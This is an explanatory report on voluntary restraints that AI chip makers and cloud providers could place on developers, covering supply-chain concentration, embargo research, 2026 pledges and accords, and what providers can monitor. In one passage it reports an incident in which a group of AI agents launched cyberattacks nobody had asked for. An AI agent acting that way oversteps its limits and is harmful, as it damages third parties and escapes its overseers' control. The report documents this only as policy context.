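# Voluntary and non-binding restraints on suppliers of AI chips and cloud compute

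## What are voluntary restraints on AI suppliers, and whom would they address?

Voluntary restraints on AI suppliers are decisions by companies or states to withhold chips, chip-making equipment or rented computing power from an AI developer or a country when no law obliges them to. A supplier may act on its own initiative, or because a government, a group of states or the United Nations has asked it to. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies, in a few countries, make them or own enough to rent out. Governments already restrict part of this trade by law, most visibly through US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, so voluntary restraints apply to the sales and rentals that remain legal.

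A *non-binding call* is a public request to withhold supply that carries no legal duty or penalty. Its *addressee* is the company or state that the callers ask to act. Its *target* is the developer or state that the callers want to deprive of that supply. A *third state* is neither caller nor target, but could supply the target or pass goods on to it. *Replacement* is supply from third states, or from companies that ignore the call, that makes up for what restrained suppliers withhold.

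### Compute, and why developers rent it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished model needs further computation to produce each answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data centres where this happens as housing tens of thousands of "AI accelerators", chips specialised for AI work.

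The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Google's Ironwood chip can perform about 4.6 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). At that theoretical maximum rate, one chip would need about 3,400 years to perform as many operations as the Grok 4 run, and 20,000 chips would need about two months.

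Because chips differ in speed, researchers count compute in "H100-equivalents". As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiply by the number of chips. A million Ironwood chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Few developers can pay for a data centre of this size up front, so many rent. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A developer that rents depends on its cloud provider as well as on the companies that made the provider's chips.

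### The supply chain

The supply chain begins with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the step that depends most on a single firm. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists only one supplier of EUV machines, the Dutch company ASML.

Chip factories, or foundries, come next. Most companies that design AI chips own no factory and pay a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* (2026) shows TSMC's share rising from 65% to 73% over two years. Both series cover contract-made chips of every kind, including cheap ones. For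 advanced chips alone, MacroPolo puts TSMC's share at 90%.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside it in the same package and feeds it data. Three companies sell it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT has reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory chips that includes HBM, but it does not appear in the HBM figures.

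If suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging held back from AI customers, few others would be affected. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, and a similar share of capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processor to memory. They used only about 12% of advanced processor production, most of which went into phones, PCs and other goods, so a halt to sales of EUV machines would hit the phone industry too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that all three HBM makers are effectively sold out. A buyer refused by one therefore could not simply turn to another.

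Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design. Its chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chip companies shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. The other main designers are AMD and Amazon, also American, and Huawei of China. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan calculation that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's processors and the in-house chips of all the big American cloud companies. A customer that Nvidia turned away might therefore find another designer, but the chip would probably still be made by TSMC.

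The last step is the cloud companies, which buy chips and rent out their use. Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and China's Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX/xAI 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). These shares cover all cloud services, of which AI makes up about a third.

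Chip ownership is a better guide to who could withhold compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

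### Who the addressees would be

A call for restraint on AI compute could therefore address only a few companies. Few states could act on it either, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands host nearly all the relevant firms. China is the main state outside this group.

Chip makers cannot easily reach a particular developer, because they mostly sell to other suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia could decline to sell to Microsoft, but Microsoft decides which developers use the chips it buys. A call aimed at one developer would therefore most naturally address the cloud company, which can restrict or end that developer's access.

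Some developers do not rent their compute, so there is no cloud provider to address. Google trains frontier models (the most capable of their time) on its own chips in its own data centres, so a call to stop supplying Google's AI laboratory would be a call on Google to restrain itself. The alternative would be to address companies further up the supply chain, such as Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google, or TSMC. Independent developers that rent compute are the most exposed. Even they may have alternatives, since, as Epoch AI points out, a great deal of the world's AI compute is not being used by the leading AI laboratories.

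Third states matter because compute moves easily. Chinese companies increasingly use American chips in overseas data centres, particularly in Southeast Asia, according to a JPMorgan report described by NDTV Profit. The report also says that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after US export controls began. A billing address does not show where a chip ended up, so this rise only hints at rerouting.

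### Four forms of restraint

The forms differ in who speaks to whom. The last two rows of the table give the binding measures for comparison.

| Measure | Who speaks | Addressee | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's pledge | A supplier, to the public | Itself | Criticism, perhaps lost business |
| Government request | A government | Companies under its jurisdiction | Nothing in law |
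| Call on states | Other states or the UN | States | Diplomatic pressure |
| Shared code | Suppliers, to one another | Members of the group | Complaints from other members |
| Export control | A government, through law | Exporters under its jurisdiction | Loss of licences, fines, prosecution |
| Binding sanction | The UN Security Council or a government | States, or companies under that government's law | Breach of international law, or domestic penalties |

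A pledge is the weakest of these restraints because the supplier that made it can withdraw it. But it can cover business that export controls do not, because a supplier can also refuse domestic customers. Export controls mainly concern goods and technology that go to foreign buyers, so they give a government little power over an American cloud company that rents American data centres to an American developer.

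A government that asks its own companies for restraint could usually have tried to legislate instead, but it may lack the votes or want to avoid an open breach with the target country. The classic case is the US "moral embargo" of 1938 and 1939, in which the government asked companies not to sell aircraft and related goods to countries that bombed civilians. The request left the decision to the companies, whereas an export control would have required them to get a licence for each sale.

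Calls on states reach suppliers only indirectly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) archive *Arms embargoes* separates legally binding embargoes from those that are "solely political commitments", and lists 29 mandatory UN embargoes and five non-mandatory ones. The political commitments are voluntary, so states are free to ignore them. But a state that decides to take part may enforce the embargo on its own companies through its ordinary licensing law, which makes compliance compulsory for them.

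Members of a shared code agree on what they will all refuse to sell. States that export nuclear goods have such codes, and companies could write one too, though that would raise competition law issues. A shared code gives each member less reason to fear that another member will take the business it turns down, but rivals outside the group may still take it. A binding UN sanction, by contrast, applies to every UN member state, including those that would never have joined a suppliers' group.

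### The backstop

In practice, the line between a request and a command is less sharp than it appears in the table, because many requests have a backstop, meaning a law, licence power or other penalty that could follow if the addressee ignores them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the US House of Representatives, would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of controlled American chips in foreign data centres. If the US government asked cloud companies today to refuse such customers, they would weigh the request knowing that a law might follow.

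UN practice has a similar pattern. SIPRI lists five targets of non-mandatory UN arms embargoes, and four of them (South Africa, Eritrea, Ethiopia and Afghanistan) later came under mandatory ones. SIPRI has also compared 21 cases in which the UN threatened an arms embargo with 27 mandatory embargoes between 1990 and 2006. The possibility of a binding rule makes it difficult to judge how well voluntary measures work, because an addressee that complies may be responding to the request itself or to the law it expects.

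A legal duty does not guarantee enforcement. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002), in *Sanctions Sans Commitment*, examined the mandatory arms embargoes on Somalia, Liberia and Rwanda in the early 1990s and found no serious effort to enforce any of them. The UN committee in charge of the Somalia embargo rarely met. A voluntary call should therefore be compared with binding measures as governments actually enforce them.

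### Three tests of success

Whether a call for restraint has worked depends on what one measures. One test is compliance, or whether the addressees withhold what the callers asked them to. Another is supply, or whether the target ends up with less compute than it would otherwise have had. The third is whether the target changes course, for example by halting a training run or accepting inspections.

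The last two have close counterparts in research on arms embargoes. *A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes* (Brzoska, 2009) distinguishes three levels of effectiveness: a change in the target's policy (level I), a change in the flow of arms to the target (level II), and the satisfaction of those who imposed the embargo (level III). *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) defines embargoes as measures to signal disapproval or to modify the target's behaviour. Governments can therefore be satisfied with an embargo that others ignore, because it still signals their disapproval.

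*Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska, 2008) analysed 74 cases from 1990 to 2005 and found notable effects on arms imports in about 30% of them. Effects on the target's policy were much more limited, although the link between embargoes and policy change grew stronger the longer an embargo lasted. Embargoes were more effective when more countries took part and put more effort into implementation, but the paper concludes that they rarely change policy on their own. *Putting teeth in the tiger* (Brzoska and Lopez, 2009) goes further, stating that past arms embargoes neither stopped wars nor changed the political behaviour of their targets.

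So a call can pass the first test and fail the third. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 61% of the cloud market, all honoured a request to stop renting to a developer, that developer could still sign with Oracle and CoreWeave, or with a data centre in a third state, and carry on. If it could not replace the lost supply, it might train a smaller model and keep the plans to which the callers objected. Compliance also has no effect when an addressee promises to withhold something it was never going to sell.

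Restraints can pass the supply test without cutting off supply completely. Cortright and colleagues argue that an arms embargo need not catch every weapon if it makes supply prohibitively expensive. The same reasoning applies to compute, because the size of the stock matters so much. A target that kept its old chips but got no new ones would soon fall behind its competitors, since Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

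A fall in a target's supply may be hard to detect. Epoch AI's sales estimates are among the most detailed available to the public, but the high end of their uncertainty ranges is mostly about twice the low end. Its ownership figures count rented compute as the cloud company's, regardless of who uses it. A restraint that cut one developer's compute by a quarter could easily go unnoticed in this data.

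## What have chip makers and cloud companies been asked to do, and what have they promised?

The best-known calls of 2026 to slow AI development addressed AI developers and governments, not the companies that supply developers with chips and computing power. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has still said that he would stop selling to a developer of unsafe AI. But the written commitments that Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have joined since 2023 cover only the models a company builds itself, not what it sells to others.

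### The 2026 calls and their addressees

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories argued that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all the leading developers together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the letter asked for help preparing for later coordination, not for a change in the pace of development now.

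The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later reached 1,224. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names Google and Microsoft among the signatories' employers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. Staff at two of the three largest cloud companies therefore supported the request, but they signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

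The US government had just shown that it could restrain developers directly. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). These measures applied to particular models that developers had already built. The signatories wanted a way to slow development itself across all leading companies and countries at once.

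Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

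His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

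None of these steps gives chip makers or cloud companies a task. The plan also doesn't require developers to use less compute, since Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. A supplier that agreed with the whole plan would have no reason to refuse to supply a developer that followed it, and refusal would be useful only for putting pressure on a developer that did not.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, are also suppliers because they rent out computing power, but the plan Musk and Hassabis endorsed was for developers. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) adds that Hassabis had stepped down from running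 Google's AI efforts in August, which makes it even harder to read his support as a promise about Google's cloud business.

In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. All five would regulate developers. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

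Amodei wants to use legal limits on chip supply as leverage against China. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. The National reports that he has also pushed for a new measure to curb China's access to chips, which has met opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML is based. For American developers, he relies on example, outside evaluators and, eventually, regulation.

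He trusts in example because of what he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose Anthropic for that reason, and the companies they turned down become more interested in the same practice. Mowshowitz objects, in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic must also race to build more powerful AI to set this example, which draws others into the same race. The mechanism looks even weaker for suppliers, because a developer has little reason to prefer a chip maker that might one day cut it off.

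*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI. The demand is directed at states, so it would reach chip makers and cloud companies only indirectly.

There are practical reasons to start with developers, who know the most about their models and can slow one risky project without giving up the rest of their computing. A supplier knows much less, and its main remedy is to withhold compute that the developer may also be using for harmless work or safety research. Amodei is also in an awkward position, because a call on suppliers to police developers would ask Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main cloud providers, to police Anthropic.

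### Nvidia's answers

In September, Huang opposed the slowdown. He told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can, and he publicly agreed with Trump on the matter. The same month, he attended a meeting on AI that King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland. He argued there that each company is responsible for deploying its technology safely and that a coordinated pause was the wrong approach, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026).

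A few days later, according to Freedom Bunker, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories cannot make their models safe, "then I think the answer is that we have to shut ..." By "we" he may have meant the government or society at large, in which case he was describing legal action rather than making a promise on Nvidia's behalf.

He was more specific in mid-October, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. He replied, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* reports that he qualified this by saying Nvidia would talk to the customer first. He added that Nvidia does not run other people's companies, that its technology is general-purpose, and that there is a limit to how far it will judge what others do with it.

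This is consistent with what Huang said in September. He rejects a slowdown that would apply to every developer, but the refusal he describes would apply only to a single company that had behaved irresponsibly. His answer therefore offers little to people who want to slow the whole frontier, though those worried about one reckless developer could at least quote it back to him.

The value of that statement depends on who would decide that a developer was unsafe. Huang named no outside body, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, so the decision would presumably rest with Nvidia. But Nvidia has a strong interest in finding its customers safe, because its revenue comes from them. It also competes with customers such as Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. If Nvidia declared one of them unsafe, that company could say the motive was commercial.

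Huang did not define "unsafe" either, which could mean a model that causes harm, a model that fails a test, or a company with careless procedures. Amodei treated the Hugging Face incident as a warning to the whole industry. Huang, speaking some weeks later, still thought the level of concern about AI was unwarranted, and he spoke of young companies going through growing pains. His threshold for cutting off a customer therefore seems to be well above an incident of that kind, and the damage might already have happened by the time a developer had plainly crossed it.

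Huang spoke of halting supply to a customer, but did not explain whether that includes a developer, such as OpenAI, that rents Nvidia's chips from cloud companies. Chips that Nvidia had already delivered would keep running. He also gave no deadline for the conversation that would precede a halt, and no conditions for resuming sales.

An answer in an interview is even easier to withdraw than a published pledge, and the people who speak for Nvidia can change. The National reported in December that Huang had quit and then returned to Nvidia. Still, his answer has some value for anyone making a non-binding request. Huang accepted that a chip maker may refuse a customer on safety grounds, so he could not easily dismiss a future request by saying that such decisions are none of Nvidia's business.

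In the same interview he described a donation of $250 million over five years for British research on AI safety. Nvidia will give it as time on advanced computers, which universities including Oxford and University College London will use to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia's data-centre business brings in that much revenue about every five hours. The extra compute may well help the safety researchers, but the donation doesn't withhold compute from anyone.

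### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Suppliers had made public promises about AI safety before the debate of 2026. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The table shows where the main suppliers stand on both, and on a third agreement that the White House published in September 2026.

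| Supplier | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Joined in September | Joined after the summit | Signed |
| Google | Joined in July | Joined at the summit | Signed |
| Microsoft | Joined in July | Joined at the summit | Chief executive attended but did not sign |
| Amazon | Joined in July | Joined at the summit | Founder attended but did not sign |
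| Samsung | No | Joined at the summit | No |
| AMD | No | No | Chief executive attended but did not sign |
| TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix, Oracle, CoreWeave | No | No | No |

All the suppliers that joined the agreement also build AI models, and they joined as model developers. TSMC and ASML are much harder to replace than most of the signatories, but the agreement is about how to develop models, so its commitments don't apply to them.

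In the White House commitments of 2023, companies made eight promises. They would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, with help from outside experts. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with large social problems. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

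Nothing in this list restricts whom a company may supply. The promise to share information comes closest. A cloud company that learned a customer was training a dangerous AI model could warn others in the spirit of that promise, although its duty of confidentiality to the customer might prevent this. It could also keep renting computing power to that customer without breaking any of its promises.

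The Seoul commitments are stricter because each company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below thresholds it has set. These mark the point beyond which the company would consider the risks intolerable, and it explains how it will stay below them. The promise covers only a company's own models, so Microsoft, which made it, did not promise to stop renting data centres to another developer that could not make its model safe.

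A supplier could settle much of what Huang left open by adopting the same design for its customers. It would publish the thresholds, state what evidence would show that a customer had crossed them, and promise to suspend service until the customer had reduced the risk.

Companies have kept these promises unevenly. According to Longterm Wiki, the Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of the published frameworks, counts twelve companies that have one, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Publication is the easiest part to check, but it is weak evidence that a company would give up a valuable model if required to.

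*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a scoring rubric and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Because the study relied on public disclosures, a low score can mean that a company did little or that it didn't disclose what it did. A company could plausibly say that it kept quiet to avoid describing its security defences. The result is still a poor sign for promises about customers, because cloud contracts are usually confidential and outsiders would find it even harder to see whether a supplier had turned away a dangerous customer.

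The companies said in 2023 that their commitments would last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing federal rules on testing and risk assessment, so the commitments have arguably not expired, but in practice the White House has moved on to a newer agreement.

### The accord and the principles of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were at the meeting but did not sign. They did not necessarily refuse, since the White House may not have asked everyone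 present to sign.

The accord requires four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the underlying principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Huang had taken much the same position at Dumfries House.

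The controls apply to the AI models Nvidia develops, so it could meet all four requirements and still sell chips to a developer that met none. Google could likewise still sell cloud compute to such a developer.

A supplier that wanted to do more could still use the accord by requiring each large customer to show a satisfactory report from an external auditor before delivering more chips or renewing a contract. The supplier would then not have to judge the customer's models itself, which is the task Huang seemed most reluctant to take on. The auditors currently report to a committee of the audited company's board, so the supplier would have to ask its customer for the findings.

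CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the accord's signatories, including Nvidia, on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. The signatories accepted in the accord that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, which could provide a means of enforcement.

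A day later the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of the September meeting. People from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to them, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). LaCasse describes the companies as signatories, but Freedom Bunker reports that they helped draft the principles and agreed to them, though none has formally signed. The principles have no enforcement mechanism and impose no duty to report.

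They do address responsibility for harm. The National quotes them as assigning it, in proportion, to "developers and deployers". A cloud company might count as a deployer when it offers customers a finished model through its own service. It is much less clear that the phrase covers a company that only rents out machines for others to train models on, or one that makes the chips.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go beyond principles and use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global AI agreement that leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to Freedom Bunker. The agreement could include requests to states that host suppliers. The United States, South Korea and China belong to the G20, but Taiwan does not, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union.

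## What can a supplier stop, and what does refusing a customer cost it?

A cloud company can end a customer's access to computing power almost immediately. A chip maker can withhold only chips it has not yet delivered, which limits the effect of the refusal that Huang described in October. The effect of either action depends on how much other suppliers provide instead, and the cost to the supplier depends largely on who else wants the refused chips.

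### What a cloud company can do and what it can see

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as rules against money laundering use banks. They describe four roles:

- As securers, cloud companies protect customers' models and data from theft, with guards and locks at the data centre and with firewalls and up-to-date firmware on the machines.
- As record keepers, they store information about who their customers are and how much compute each one uses, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
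- As verifiers, they check that a customer is who it claims to be and that its work matches its description.
- As enforcers, they limit or end the access of a customer that breaks the rules.

Cloud companies already do much of the first two as part of their normal business. However, Heim and colleagues think standard protections would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. They want the law to require all four roles, but a company could verify and enforce without a new law by writing conditions on AI development into its terms of service. Short of expelling a customer, it could reduce the number of chips the customer can use, slow or suspend one job, or withhold a large cluster until the customer proves it has met some condition.

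A cloud company does not normally read its customers' code or data, and its contracts usually forbid it. The table, which draws on Heim and colleagues, shows what the company can learn without doing so.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to show | Can a customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
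| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, probably at some loss of speed |
| Activity of the chips inside each machine | Some providers do | How much compute the work really used | Partly, probably at some loss of speed |
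| Code and training data | No | What the model is and how the customer made it | Already hidden |

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular ways and communicate little with the internet. Software trained on records from an MIT computing centre could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. That test was easier than the real task, because researchers had mostly generated the records themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Customers with something to hide would also try to change the pattern. Cutting off an innocent customer would be worse than reporting one to a regulator, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reporting.

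Without access to a developer's code or data, a cloud provider cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", in which a protected part of the chip verifies one fact about a job without revealing the rest, may one day let providers check such things. For now, a provider can enforce a limit on the size of a training run by itself, but to enforce a rule against dangerous models it would need evidence from others, such as an outside auditor or the developer's staff.

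### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so on average they achieve only a fraction of their top speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The same cluster would need about 145 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

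A cloud company knows three of these numbers from its bills and the chips' specifications. It may not know the utilisation, but it can assume 100% to calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute on these machines, which is 7.8 × 10^26 in this example. The customer may have used much less, or divided the compute among many small jobs.

A supplier can use such a ceiling to find the few customers that matter. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for reporting a training run at 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a lower speed per chip than the round number above. At either speed, very few of a cloud company's customers rent close to that many chips.

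A developer could try to stay under a threshold by changing providers partway through. If it spent 18 days of the 90-day run with each of five providers in turn, each would see only about 6 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. Each of the five would still see a customer using 100,000 chips at once, which is enough to prompt questions. Splitting the job across several sites at the same time is harder, because training at this scale normally needs chips that sit close together. But providers could add up the whole run only by comparing their records, and cloud companies do not usually tell competitors about their customers.

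### The customer identification rule

The US government once planned to make cloud companies collect some of this information. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on Executive Order 13984, which called for identity checks to combat cyberattacks, and Biden's later AI order, which added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

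The department has apparently never finished the rule. It stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026). That removed the main basis for reports on training runs, but the identity checks had a separate basis in the older order.

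Critics doubted that the checks would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that they would divert money and attention from measures that catch attackers. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American networks using valid accounts. This is a good objection to identifying every foreign customer, as the proposal required, but a weaker one to checking only customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. There are few such customers, so a provider could investigate each one as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client.

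In November 2026 the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), brought in customer checks for a narrower group. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will give companies from China, or other countries on a US restricted list, remote access to a large amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 H100s. Foreign data centres are expected to find out whether their customers are linked to these countries. If a data centre will not answer questions, the supplier has a reason to stop the sale.

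The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does much of what the Remote Access Security Act would do by statute. The rule's legal basis is uncertain because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

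Neither measure covers American developers that rent compute in the United States, so a call to restrain one of them would have to rely on whatever records the cloud company keeps for its own purposes.

### Rented compute and delivered chips

Cloud companies control both the machines and the software customers use to access them, and they already close accounts for other reasons. This gives them great power over developers that rent nearly all their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

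However, a supplier cannot easily control which of a customer's activities it stops. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. If a supplier withdrew half of that compute, OpenAI would choose what to cut. It might close a popular product and continue training, or delay its next model and leave users unaffected. A provider might limit training more effectively by taking back the large connected clusters that training needs and leaving smaller groups of chips for serving users. A sudden and complete cut-off would stop both activities and harm hospitals, schools or companies that had built services on the developer's models.

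Once an exporter has delivered chips, their owners can resell them, move them or build them into larger clusters, and diverted chips are hard to trace or reclaim, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Nvidia sells to some users directly, but others buy from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors that work with many small resellers around the world. Under US export rules, Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips. A developer that Nvidia refused could therefore try to buy the same chips from another seller.

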